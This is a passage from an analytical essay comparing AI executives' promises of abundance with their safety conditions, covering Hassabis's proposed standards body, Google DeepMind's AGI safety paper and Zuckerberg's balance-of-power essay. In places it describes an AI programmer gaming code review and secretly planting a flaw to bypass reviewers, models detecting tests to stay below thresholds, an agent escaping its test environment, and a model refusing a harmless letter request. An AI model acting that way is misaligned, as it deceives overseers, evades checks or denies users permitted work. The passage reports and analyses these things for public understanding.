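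Altman and Pachocki's June plan does keep people involved in the research. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* points out that OpenAI had earlier aimed for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. Altman and Pachocki now say only that AI may be doing "a significant fraction" of the research by then, in tandem with people. Keeping people involved makes the plan safer if they can still judge the work and have time to do so.

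### Principles that suit the business

Some of Altman's principles also support what OpenAI was already doing. He concedes that it may "look weird" for the company to buy huge amounts of computing power on relatively small revenue and to build data centres worldwide. He explains both by his belief in universal prosperity, which he says requires much cheaper AI infrastructure.

The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* argued that Altman's idea of decentralization also suits OpenAI. Altman writes about giving everyone access to AI but doesn't propose that many competing companies provide it, so OpenAI could remain a central supplier and still say it was spreading power. The article also asked how democratic decisions about AI would work while AI companies spend millions of dollars on political lobbying.

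The best reply to this criticism is that a decision can be good for both the company and the public. If billions of people are to use AI, somebody has to build the data centres, and a company that does so may reasonably expect to make money. But the need for more data centres doesn't show that OpenAI should own so many of them. OpenAI later answered part of the criticism by saying in its June plan that many companies and countries should be able to build AI, and in its November 2026 statement that competition helps prevent a concentration of power.

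OpenAI's response to safety rules that would restrict it is better evidence of its commitment to safety than whether its principles are convenient. In its June policy agenda, the company supports California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and says that a federal agency should have to test the most capable models. It also wants a federal law that would override state laws on the same risks. In *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026), Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called an earlier OpenAI policy paper, from April, a real improvement and praised its ideas on audits and incident reports. But he pointed out that a political group whose biggest donor was OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was campaigning against Alex Bores, the main sponsor of the RAISE Act.

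## Hassabis on radical abundance

Demis Hassabis made most of his promises about AI in interviews until he published an essay in July 2026. Altman chooses his own subjects in his blog posts, but an interviewer may never ask Hassabis about danger, and other journalists may later quote his promise without his answer about risk. It therefore matters who brought up safety in each interview and what Hassabis named as the obstacle.

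Hassabis hopes for what he calls "radical abundance", a world in which AI has helped make energy and materials so plentiful that people no longer have to compete for them.

### The interviews of 2025 and 2026

"If everything goes well," Hassabis told WIRED in mid-2025, "then we should be in an era of radical abundance". He said AGI could cure terrible diseases, lengthen lives and find new sources of energy, and that people would begin to colonise the galaxy in 2030, as Burleigh (2025) reported in *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years*. The condition is prominent because it opens the sentence, but "everything" is as vague as it was in Amodei's 2024 essay. The only worry in Burleigh's article is job losses, which Hassabis played down by saying that new technology tends to create better jobs.

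He had named a more definite obstacle about four months earlier, when he said at an international AI summit in Paris that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. He added that rules work only if most countries agree to them, and that countries seemed to be cooperating less, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025).

Hassabis made the next promise in a Davos interview that Fortune published in February 2026. Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, asked how he felt about his responsibility to steer AI in a direction good for society, workers and Google. She did not mention danger, but Hassabis raised the risks himself after talking about competition. He said that "bad actors" could misuse AI and that the technology would bring risks of its own as it became more autonomous. In the transcript, *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through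 an innovator’s dilemma* (2026), he also said he hoped the market would reward safety, because a bank or a medical company will want guarantees about what its AI systems do. That may be true of faults that hurt the customer, but a bank has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen.

At the end, Shontell asked Hassabis for his boldest prediction. He said that "done right", AI would bring a golden era of discovery in 10 to 15 years, followed by radical abundance and travel to the stars. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Google’s Nobel-winning AI leader sees a ‘renaissance’ ahead*, reported the same interview but started the quotation just after "done right", which removed the condition. Lichtenberg also presented the main obstacle as Google's "innovator's dilemma", its need to build AI products that may undermine its search business, and left out misuse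 and loss of control.

In May 2026 Hassabis told Google's developer conference that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity". He later told Axios that he had chosen provocative words to get governments and economists to prepare. This time he named an unprepared society as the obstacle. He still expected AGI around 2030, possibly 2029, and thought the coming year of AI agents would be "a practice run". Axios' *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that safety "needs to be accelerated", but it omits the reporter's questions, so readers cannot tell whether he or the reporter raised the subject.

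Hassabis went furthest that same week at Stanford University, in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published for its business school. Jonathan Levin, the university's president, brought up the public's fear of AI and asked whether the labs should still regulate themselves. Hassabis replied that the public was right to be concerned. He said the companies were in the most ferocious competition the technology industry had ever seen, and that the United States and China were also in a race.

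He called this a prisoners' dilemma, a situation in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. Suppose two labs must each decide whether to spend an extra month on testing (the numbers are invented):

| | Lab B tests | Lab B skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A tests | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| Lab A skips testing | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

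Each lab does better by skipping, whatever the other does, so both skip and get 2, although they could have had 3. A rule that binds both labs could change those numbers, but good intentions don't.

Hassabis also told Levin that, with a magic wand, he would have built AGI in a shared research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, with the best scientists checking each other's work. AGI might then have arrived ten years later, he said, but people would not have had to wait for the benefits, because researchers could have spun off specialised systems along the way. His example is AlphaFold, which predicted the structures of 200 million proteins and which three million researchers now use. He thinks chatbots ended this plan by turning AI into a product that companies could improve with money and engineering.

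This puts Hassabis close to Tegmark, who also thinks that controllable, specialised AI could deliver many of the cures. If both are right, much of the promised progress in medicine does not depend on reaching AGI quickly. Hassabis also expects people to use the resources of the whole solar system within 10 to 30 years "if we get the technology right", but he doesn't suggest that specialised systems could make this possible.

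### The conditions in the July essay

In "A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age", Hassabis covers the benefits of AI in a few paragraphs and spends most of the rest on risk and testing. He expects AI to speed up drug discovery and help develop clean energy and new materials, and he says its impact might be ten times that of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. He is more careful about abundance here than in the interviews. He writes that people "could even reach a point" where resources no longer limit human progress, and he does not mention the galaxy.

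Hassabis's first condition concerns how developers behave. He says AGI will be hugely beneficial "if built and deployed responsibly". A company could act responsibly by every standard of its day and still lose control of a system that nobody understood well enough.

A few paragraphs later, Hassabis writes that people "will need robust safeguards" to keep control of AI systems that act with increasing independence and improve themselves. Amodei's 2024 essay did not mention loss of control in its footnote on self-improvement. Hassabis places the problem "on the horizon", after cyberattacks and biological and nuclear threats, which makes it sound fairly distant. But he had told Axios in May that all the leading labs were "quite focused" on self-improving AI, and his essay puts AGI "only a few short years away".

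The third condition is time. Hassabis is confident that people can deal with the technical risks, "but only if we give ourselves the time and space" to get the next step right. He adds, "Currently, as a field and as a wider society, we aren't doing that."

In their essays, Amodei and Altman say that a condition must hold, or assume that it will, whereas Hassabis says here that one is not being met now. His "only if" is stronger than the usual "if", because it makes time necessary for success. The two sentences together imply that people are not on course to solve the technical risks. Hassabis doesn't say this explicitly, and he ends the essay with a "new golden age" that people can enter by "safely stewarding AGI into the world".

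Hassabis blames the commercial and geopolitical race for AI progress outpacing understanding. He includes Google in his "we", but he doesn't offer to slow Google down alone. The prisoners' dilemma explains why, since a lab that slowed down alone would lose ground without stopping the race.

Hassabis returns to the conditions near the end. He writes that to reach the benefits, "the technical foundations" must be right and the world must coordinate around a shared framework. Even then, he says, people would have to work out how everyone can thrive in an economy without scarcity and what would give their lives purpose. He thinks technologists should not answer those questions alone.

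### Why he expects people to solve the technical risks

The reason Hassabis gives in the essay is that he has "always believed in the power of human ingenuity and creativity to solve any problem". He describes no method for controlling a self-improving system and does not mention Google DeepMind's own technical paper on AGI safety. He calls for rigorous science and for the best minds to work together. Both would improve the chances of solving the problem, but they are not evidence that people can find a solution in time.

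Other passages in the essay give grounds for doubt. Hassabis writes that nobody knows for sure what will happen, that even the experts disagree, and that some of the problems "will only become clearer over time", which makes it hard to be confident about solving them.

At Stanford, Hassabis also argued from history that humanity has always "figured it out when the chips are down". This argument has the same weakness as Altman's appeal to the record of gradual release.

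Hassabis's own career is better evidence, though he doesn't use it this way. DeepMind's first game-playing system spent months losing at Pong, a simple 1970s video game, without winning a point, and Hassabis wondered whether he had started 10 or 20 years too early. Then the system won a point, and soon it was winning whole games. Most people also thought predicting protein structures was at least a decade away, because scientists had worked out only about 150,000 of them. Hassabis has now seen two problems solved that had seemed hopeless, so he has some reason to expect it to happen again.

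But he picked those problems partly because they suited machine learning. Both had a clear measure of success, and a failed attempt did no harm. He told Levin that games are useful because "you can obviously practice many times in a safe scenario". Researchers who want to control a self-improving AI have no agreed measure of success, and they may not get a second attempt. Hassabis also said at Stanford that the leading scientists "definitely wouldn't agree" on a short list of the checks AI needs.

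Hassabis's claim is narrower than Altman's "we will solve the remaining problems" because he says what people can do if they have enough time. He doesn't say how much time is enough, so nobody can check whether people are getting it.

### The proposed standards body

To gain some of that time, Hassabis wants the United States to set up a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms pay for FINRA, which polices them under the supervision of the federal Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies would likewise provide most of the new body's funding, partly because testing the largest models takes expensive staff and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

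The process would work roughly as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that meets the thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", wherever it comes from.
2. The developer voluntarily hands the model over for review up to 30 days before release.
3. The body assesses the model, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on the tests that concern national security.
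4. Once the assessments have proved effective, passing them could become compulsory for any frontier model on the American market.

Some tests would look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Others would check whether an AI agent tries to deceive people or get around its safety restrictions. Hassabis also wants the body to check that a model writes out its reasoning in a form people can read. The labs would help design the first tests, but the body would later write secret ones so that developers could not tune their models to the questions. It would update the tests perhaps every three months.

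Hassabis defines a frontier model by what it can do, while Amodei's June proposal defines it by the computing power used to train it. Hassabis's rule would cover a model that took little computing power to train but turned out to be dangerous. However, it is easier to evade, because a developer, or a model that detected the test, could keep the score just below the threshold.

The voluntary stage does little about the prisoners' dilemma, because a lab that declined the review could release its model up to a month before a rival that accepted. Hassabis says that advantage drives the race. Making the review mandatory would remove it in the American market. He thinks this "could quickly follow", but doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough or what score a model would need.

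Thirty days is also very short compared with the ten years Hassabis would have accepted in his CERN plan. A month may be enough to find out that a model can help with a cyberattack, but probably not to invent a way of controlling a system that improves itself. Only one clause of the proposal, under which the body might coordinate a slowdown among the labs, could provide much more time.

In an Axios (2026) report published the same day as the essay, Hassabis said that within 18 months open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded, could have today's hacking abilities and far more serious biological and nuclear ones, beyond any government's control. His framework covers these models, but its compulsory tests would apply only to the American market. By early August, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had reached the level of the leading American systems, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto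 war* (2026).

### Reactions

The most common worry was about funding. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* welcomed testing before release but doubted that a watchdog could easily challenge the companies that funded it.

Three policy researchers, two of them former senior AI officials in the US government, developed this point in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. They compared the arrangement to credit-rating agencies, which are paid by the companies whose debt they rate and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to address this problem by having more public members than industry members on its board, but the researchers thought that might not be enough. They wanted money from outside the industry to pay for defining "safe", and the companies to pay for shared testing equipment.

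They raised other problems that FINRA has never had. A body with early access to every leading model would be one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. It would also need a guaranteed right to examine the models, because each company now decides what outsiders may see. The science of testing AI is not settled, and a certificate may become inaccurate if the system changes after testing. They did not reject the idea, however, and thought a body that reported to the SEC could be reasonable.

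In September the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian competitor, accused the big American AI labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). He said he accepted the need for guardrails but objected to who was writing them. Hassabis's proposal partly meets this objection, since it exempts models below the frontier and gives open-source developers seats on the board. But the leading labs would still help write the first tests.

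Others denied that the danger was great. The same report quotes Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying that the idea of AI destroying humanity "is not grounded on science". President Trump called the warnings "hoaxes".

### From federal oversight to self-regulation

Hassabis hoped to launch the standards body by the end of 2026 and had already discussed it with the White House, European officials and rival labs, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). The government seemed interested at first, and within days Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The SEC would have been in charge because it is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations (Fortune, 2026).

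That plan stalled. 李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it, and that the White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already been talking. On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they were going ahead with a safety body without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set rules for testing models, reporting accidents and approving outside auditors. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (李 and Stan, 2026) describes a plan that leaves out or postpones much of what Hassabis had proposed.

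| | Hassabis's proposal in July | The companies' plan in September |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Federal government | None by government |
| Testing | By the body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | Undecided whether the body would run tests itself |
| Enforcement | Passing could become compulsory for the American market | No powers announced |
| Models covered | All those above the benchmark thresholds | Meta and many open-source developers probably outside the first round |

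An industry body can start without waiting for Congress, and it could give a later regulator tests that already work. Two weeks before Hassabis published his essay, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended a stronger arrangement. AI executives had just offered G7 leaders a shared system of standards, and Brookings advised the leaders to accept it only if governments and civil society took part and the standards were enforceable.

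Enforcement matters because of the dilemma Hassabis described at Stanford. FINRA can discipline brokers because American law requires most of them to join. No law requires an AI company to join the new authority, so a lab that found the tests too slow could stay out or leave.

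## Google DeepMind's AGI safety paper

In his July 2026 essay, Hassabis bases his confidence about controlling advanced AI on human ingenuity. Fifteen months earlier, researchers at his laboratory had given a far more detailed answer in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The paper sets out how Google DeepMind hoped to prevent the worst harms from AGI and which parts of the plan nobody yet knew how to carry out.

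The paper has 30 authors and is 145 pages long. Rohin Shah, the first author, leads the laboratory's AGI safety and alignment team. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, is also an author, but Hassabis is not. Google (2025) announced the paper as "a starting point for vital conversations" with the rest of the industry. Axios reported in *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) that the Trump administration and many industry leaders were set on beating China to AGI at the time. Shah and colleagues call their work a roadmap rather than a solution, and hope it will help companies agree on standards before competition pushes them all to cut corners.

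### Severe harm

The plan covers only "severe harm", which the researchers define as an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". They don't set an exact threshold. A self-driving car crash falls below it, because fatal crashes happen regularly, and the permanent destruction of humanity is clearly above it. They think society should decide which harms in between count as severe. It is reasonable for a company to leave that decision to others, but it makes the plan's success hard to judge for those harms.

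For most risks, Shah and colleagues favour gradual release, which Altman called the best way to make AI safe. They consider it insufficient for risks of severe harm, because waiting for the first case would be too dangerous. They compare this situation to the Manhattan Project, whose physicists had to show by calculation that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere.

Acting early has risks too, because some precautions will turn out to be useless or even harmful. The researchers therefore prepare for abilities they can foresee and leave the rest for later. They focus on an AI that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They defer the new risks of superintelligence to future research, so the plan does not cover the systems that Altman and Zuckerberg write about.

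### The four classes of risk

Shah and colleagues sort risks by the kind of remedy they need:

- **Misuse:** a user tells the AI to do harm that its developer did not intend, such as attacking a power station's computers.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. For example, it gives a convincing answer that it knows to be wrong.
- **Mistakes:** the AI does harm without knowing it. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because nobody told it that the line needed maintenance.
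- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the way many people, organisations and AI systems interact, and changing any one of them would not have prevented it.

The researchers classify loss of control by its cause instead of making it a separate class of risk. They count it as misuse if someone deliberately sets an AI free, as misalignment if the AI escapes by itself, and as a structural risk if society slowly hands its decisions over to machines.

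The paper deals only with misuse and misalignment. Its general plan is to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would abuse them, train models to pursue the intended goals, and monitor and restrict the models in case the training fails.

The researchers set mistakes aside because they involve no adversary, so ordinary safety engineering should work about as well as it does for human error. They name two exceptions. In military use, competition may push armies to deploy AI despite the danger. In scientific research, an AI might invent something terrible without realising it. Their example is "mirror life", which scientists have already warned about but which an AI working without that warning might have developed. The scientific exception matters for the abundance essays because Amodei and Hassabis both hope that AI will do a great deal of new biology very quickly.

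The paper excludes structural risks because each needs its own remedy, often a new law or institution that a developer cannot create alone. Shah and colleagues do not consider these risks minor, and they call governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work, since an attacker can switch to a less careful company's model. A disaster could therefore happen even if Google DeepMind carries out its whole plan successfully.

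Treating misuse and misalignment separately has a drawback. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, since an AI that faithfully pursues its user's goals will also do so for a terrorist. Shah and colleagues partly avoid this problem by defining alignment in terms of what the developer intends, so an aligned model can refuse the terrorist. But they note that anyone who obtains a model's weights can often remove its safeguards with a little extra training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think some alignment methods could avoid the trade-off in principle, and they consider good governance essential.

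### Five assumptions about AI progress

The plan depends on five assumptions about how AI will develop. Shah and colleagues state each one and give the evidence for it, so readers can ask what would happen to the plan if one were wrong.

The researchers expect developers to keep making AI more capable with present methods, using more computing power, more data and better algorithms. The computing power behind the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, and they think this could plausibly continue until 2030. If progress stalled instead, much of their research would matter less, but there would also be less danger. Progress toward the benefits Hassabis promises would probably stall too. If a different method took over, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate, and the researchers say they would have to "fundamentally reconsider" their approach.

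The researchers assume that AI will not stop at human level. AI already beats the best people at chess, Go and predicting protein structures, and they found no principled reason for progress to stop there. They conclude that people will need AI to help them supervise AI. If AI did stop at human level, human experts could check any one system's work and the plan would be more elaborate than necessary, though supervising millions of fast systems would still be difficult.

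Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, but Google DeepMind's researchers find it plausible that powerful AI will exist by 2030, so they concentrate on safety measures that developers can quickly add to present systems. If AGI took decades, this focus would have drawn effort away from slower work that might provide stronger guarantees, such as mathematical proofs about how a system behaves. They recommend funding some of that work anyway. If AGI came very soon, developers would have to make do with whatever methods were ready.

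**AI research may speed itself up.** Here Shah and colleagues borrow a growth model from economics. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and I the amount of research effort:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The constant θ sets the overall pace, β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra effort helps. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Effort then rises in proportion to the software's efficiency, so I = cA, and the formula becomes:

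growth rate of A = θ × c^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each improvement makes the next one come faster if the ratio λ/β is above 1, and progress slows down if it is below 1. The ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. Erdil and colleagues, whom the paper cites, estimated it at 0.83 for computer chess, with a standard error of 0.15. Their median estimates for several other fields were above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which makes its estimate of speed too high, and growth in the number of chips, which makes it too low.

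Shah and colleagues conclude only that a runaway acceleration in AI progress is plausible. Without one, people would have more time and the plan would lose little. If one occurred, AI would have to speed up safety research as well, which OpenAI is also counting on. The researchers admit they cannot predict whether automation would help safety research as much as capabilities research.

Google DeepMind's researchers expect progress to be roughly gradual, meaning that AI's general abilities will not leap far ahead of the computing power, data and research effort that go into them. Scores on broad tests have tended to rise smoothly. The researchers found only a few cases in which a model went from guessing to scoring more than 90 per cent on a task in one step, such as GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems.

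Much of the plan depends on this last assumption, just as OpenAI's gradual release depends on small steps. If surprises were large and frequent, the researchers write, adequate protection would become "economically infeasible". They add that a surprise could happen without any new model, if someone outside the company discovered a technique that gives an already released system abilities nobody had tested for.

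Gradual progress in this sense can still be very fast. If automated researchers did a year's work in a week, each step might be as small as before, but people would have only a week to react to a year's worth of steps.

### The open problems

Shah and colleagues call misalignment an open problem and do not claim to know how hard it is. At one extreme, current training methods may be largely sufficient. At the other, it may be impossible to oversee a system with superhuman abilities.

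Google DeepMind's researchers worry most about "deceptive alignment", in which an AI has a long-term goal that it knows people do not want, and deliberately takes power away from them to achieve it. They imagine an AI programmer that developers reward for each piece of code they accept. It learns to get code accepted rather than to write good code, and takes shortcuts when reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the developers trust it and check it less, it secretly adds a flaw that lets it bypass their reviews.

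This would require three things together. The researchers think AI will very likely learn to plan well enough, and that flawed rewards are very common. They are least sure whether training would produce a harmful long-term goal, a possibility they rate as "very unlikely to plausible".

In early 2025, there was no reliable way to measure how misaligned a model was, and interpretability was too young to settle the question. The best argument that current models were safe was that they could not cause severe harm even if they tried, and Google DeepMind's researchers warned that this argument "may stop applying soon". For misuse, they could measure how hard it was to get around a model's safeguards, but could not reliably translate that into an overall level of risk. Removing a dangerous ability from a model altogether had "so far remained elusive".

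For superintelligence, Google DeepMind shares OpenAI's hope that each aligned generation of AI will help align the next. Monitoring alone would not be enough, because it might stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster but would not make the model "try its best" at alignment research.

The researchers spend about five pages on benefits. They write that AGI could raise living standards worldwide "if deployed safely, widely and cost-effectively". They cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's estimate that bringing everyone up to a respectable standard for a developed country would raise GDP tenfold. They expect better teaching, more accurate diagnoses and faster drug discovery, but they do not promise an end to disease or give dates. They write that giving up such benefits would "require significant evidence", which fits awkwardly with their argument for taking precautions against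 severe harm before the evidence is conclusive.

### The paper and the interviews

Hassabis was much bolder than the paper when he discussed the same technology that month. He described his hopes for AI in a television interview, summarised in CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*, and in a conversation with TIME, published as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025). The table pairs each promise with a related open problem.

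| What Hassabis hoped for in April 2025 | Related problem that the paper leaves open |
|---|---|
| An end to disease, perhaps within a decade (CBS News) | Removing dangerous abilities from a model without losing useful ones |
| Clean energy at almost no cost (Perrigo) | Judging the work of an AI that is more capable than its overseers |
| Travel to the stars (Perrigo) | The new risks of superintelligence, if the journey needs it |
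| An economy that scarce resources no longer limit (Perrigo) | A gradual loss of control as AI takes over economic and political decisions |

Neither published interview mentions the paper, though TIME condensed its interview and may have cut a reference. Shah and colleagues do not mention Hassabis's forecasts in their section on benefits.

A research paper exists to list problems, while an interview has room only for short answers to broad questions, so the contrast between the paper and Hassabis's interviews is easy to overstate. When TIME asked Hassabis for the best case, he made it conditional on people building AI "properly and responsibly". Asked about the dangers, he named "two main buckets of risk", misuse and the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems, which are close to the two classes that the paper covers. He called control "an extremely difficult challenge" and said that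 nobody knew enough to put a number on the risk. VentureBeat quoted his fear of "a race to the bottom for safety", a danger that Shah and colleagues describe in almost the same words.

A less generous reading is that the public heard the promise without the technical caveats. Hassabis gave a rough date for the end of disease but none for solving the control problem. He also did not tell TIME's readers that his laboratory had a plan, that its authors considered it unfinished, or that it did not cover superintelligence. Few people who heard the promise would have read the 145-page paper.

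The TIME interview fits the generous reading better, because Hassabis stated the main risks plainly and did not claim to have solved them. The CBS account is harder to defend. There he said that AI systems learn "by demonstration" and that people should give them values much as they would teach a child. This can go wrong, as it does with the paper's AI programmer, which learns the wrong goal because its reviewers miss its shortcuts and keep rewarding it. A viewer who heard only the comparison with a child would probably think the problem was easier than Hassabis's own researchers did.

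### Reactions and later work

In *Import AI 407*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) praised Google DeepMind's honesty about misalignment. He imagined a carmaker announcing that its trucks sometimes broke the speed limit when they thought nobody was watching, and that no one was sure why. He was puzzled that similar statements from AI companies drew so little attention, and noted that some people took them for clever marketing.

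The AI scientist Heidy Khlaaf and others disputed the paper's conclusions, according to All Global News' *DeepMind's AGI Safety Paper*. The definition of AGI is one weak point, because "a wide range of non-physical tasks" does not specify which tasks count. Two people could test the same system and disagree about whether it had reached the level the plan is meant for.

In June 2026 the laboratory published a 35-page roadmap. According to Fortune (2026), it acknowledges that nobody may ever fully solve alignment and includes plans for AI agents that turn against the company. If alignment is never fully solved, people may have to get cures from systems they can contain but not entirely trust. The 2025 paper's point about alignment research, that preventing a model from doing harm does not ensure that it does its best work, could then apply to medicine too.

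Three months later, Legg, Hassabis and the Google executive James Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, partly to make complex research accessible to the public (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). Its website lists Hassabis's July essay, which refers to a "new golden age", alongside a new one by Shah and Anca Dragan, another author of the 2025 paper. The new essay discusses an unsolved safety problem.

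Shah and Dragan's essay is about monitoring models' written reasoning, the method OpenAI mainly relies on. They see a worrying decline in the transparency of this reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. They think companies can keep building more capable models if they design them so that their reasoning stays readable, but they fear that competition will weaken the incentive to do so, and they see a role for regulation. The 2025 paper had left governance, including this kind of competitive pressure, out of scope.

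## Zuckerberg on superintelligence for everyone

Zuckerberg puts his hopes in competition between AI companies, which worries Shah and Dragan. In his August 2026 essay, he argues that people will be safe if everyone has a superintelligent agent, because the agents and their owners will keep each other in check. Three texts he published earlier led up to this argument.

### From open source to personal superintelligence

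In July 2024 Zuckerberg published a letter in favour of open-source AI, by which he mostly meant models whose weights anyone can download. He called it "necessary for a positive AI future" and predicted that it would spread the benefits of AI, prevent a small number of companies from concentrating power and help society deploy the technology more safely. He was more cautious on a podcast that year, saying that a big change in AI's abilities might make it unsafe to release a model this way, according to Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*.

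He repeated the caution in *Personal Superintelligence*, his July 2025 Meta letter promising everyone an AI that would help them achieve their goals. He wrote that superintelligence "will raise novel safety concerns", and that Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not name the concerns, and his next sentence begins with "Still" and returns to empowering people. He had opened the letter by reporting that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly, but he did not say whether this was one of the concerns.

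Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI earlier that year, objected that under Zuckerberg's promise, business owners would get a superintelligence too, and "they will personally choose to automate others' work, if they can". Futurism also quoted his view that no lab had a solution to alignment.

By July 2026 Zuckerberg was treating superintelligence as a certainty. In his Wall Street Journal piece he wrote that the defining question "isn't whether superintelligence will exist" but who will have access to it, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). Meta's much longer essay followed on August 10. Zuckerberg told Heath (2026), in *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, that he was publishing it then because Meta was "very close to having substantially stronger models".

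The same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer, ending a pause in its open releases. Zuckerberg promised to release "some" open-source models, which allows for the caution he expressed in 2025, but he didn't explain how Meta would choose them.

### The argument for a balance of power

Zuckerberg does not ignore loss of control. He lists keeping control of superintelligence among the concerns Meta has to address, and he calls it the "ultimate question". What he denies is that developers can answer it by perfecting the technology until they have one benevolent superintelligence. His alternative, in Meta's August essay, goes roughly like this:

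1. People's values conflict, so no single AI can be benevolent to everyone.
2. Safety therefore has to come from a balance of power, in which people and institutions with competing interests check each other. Giving everyone a superintelligent agent is the way to create it.
3. People will adopt an agent only if they trust it, and they won't trust one that puts its maker's values ahead of their interests.
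4. If billions of people use and scrutinise these agents, developers must therefore have solved alignment to individuals.
5. This "should be sufficient" to create the balance of power that a safe future needs.

He supports the second claim with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now, because the richer side can often hire the better lawyer. Similarly, one person with a superintelligence for cybersecurity could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and repair the weaknesses first.

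These examples are persuasive about the danger of monopoly. In both, the danger comes from one person having an ability that others lack, and sharing it removes that advantage. The cybersecurity example also fits some experience with open-source software, which Zuckerberg says has proved more secure because more people can find its flaws. He adds that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had recently relied on open models to patch its systems after a security incident.

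That incident also supports a different worry, that developers may fail to contain their own systems. Open models helped the victim recover, but according to Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, the attack came from an OpenAI agent that should have been confined to a test environment.

Zuckerberg relies largely on the thought experiments and offers little other evidence. Illingworth (2026), in *Meta Says The Future of AI Is For Everyone (It Isn't)*, noted that the essay has no footnotes, links or references.

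### Conflicting values and unequal agents

People's values do conflict, and Zuckerberg gives a good example of an AI taking sides. He writes that one leading model refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing was unethical. But people who disagree about testing nearly all agree that an AI should not kill them or stop them from switching it off. An AI could meet that standard without being benevolent to everyone in Zuckerberg's sense.

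Zuckerberg himself relies on some common standards, because he wants agents to stay within "important legal and safety boundaries". Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future*, a critique of the essay, points out that Meta or some other institution would have to define those boundaries. Setting them in product rules and law would again raise the question of whose values count.

Zuckerberg's comparison with democracy has a similar gap. He writes that competing interests "naturally check and balance each other", as they do in Western governments. Serious Insights replies that people designed those checks through constitutions, courts and enforceable rights. Without such rules, competitors may collude or start an arms race.

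The lawyer example also assumes that everyone's lawyer is equally good. Zuckerberg plans a free version for billions of people and an auction for extra computing power. If a tenant's free agent can spend one hour on a case and the landlord's paid agent can spend a thousand, both sides have a superintelligent lawyer, but the landlord's can examine far more precedents and file far more motions. PPC Land noticed that all his thought experiments compare a monopoly with universal access, leaving out the case where everyone has access but some have much more of it.

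Agents can check each other only if they fail in different ways. If a billion people's agents run on the same Meta model, they all share any hidden flaw in it. Zuckerberg says the balance would be "further enhanced" if several labs built models with different values, but protection against a flawed model comes close to requiring this variety.

AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who has long argued for decentralised AI, wrote that if every agent runs on Meta's infrastructure under Meta's licences, Meta is distributing access but keeping the power. He compared this to "home ownership in a company town", in a response quoted in Shimabukuro's (2026) round-up of the first day's reactions. Downloadable models partly address his concern, since people can run them on their own machines, but few people own enough hardware to run the strongest ones.

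### What use by billions would prove

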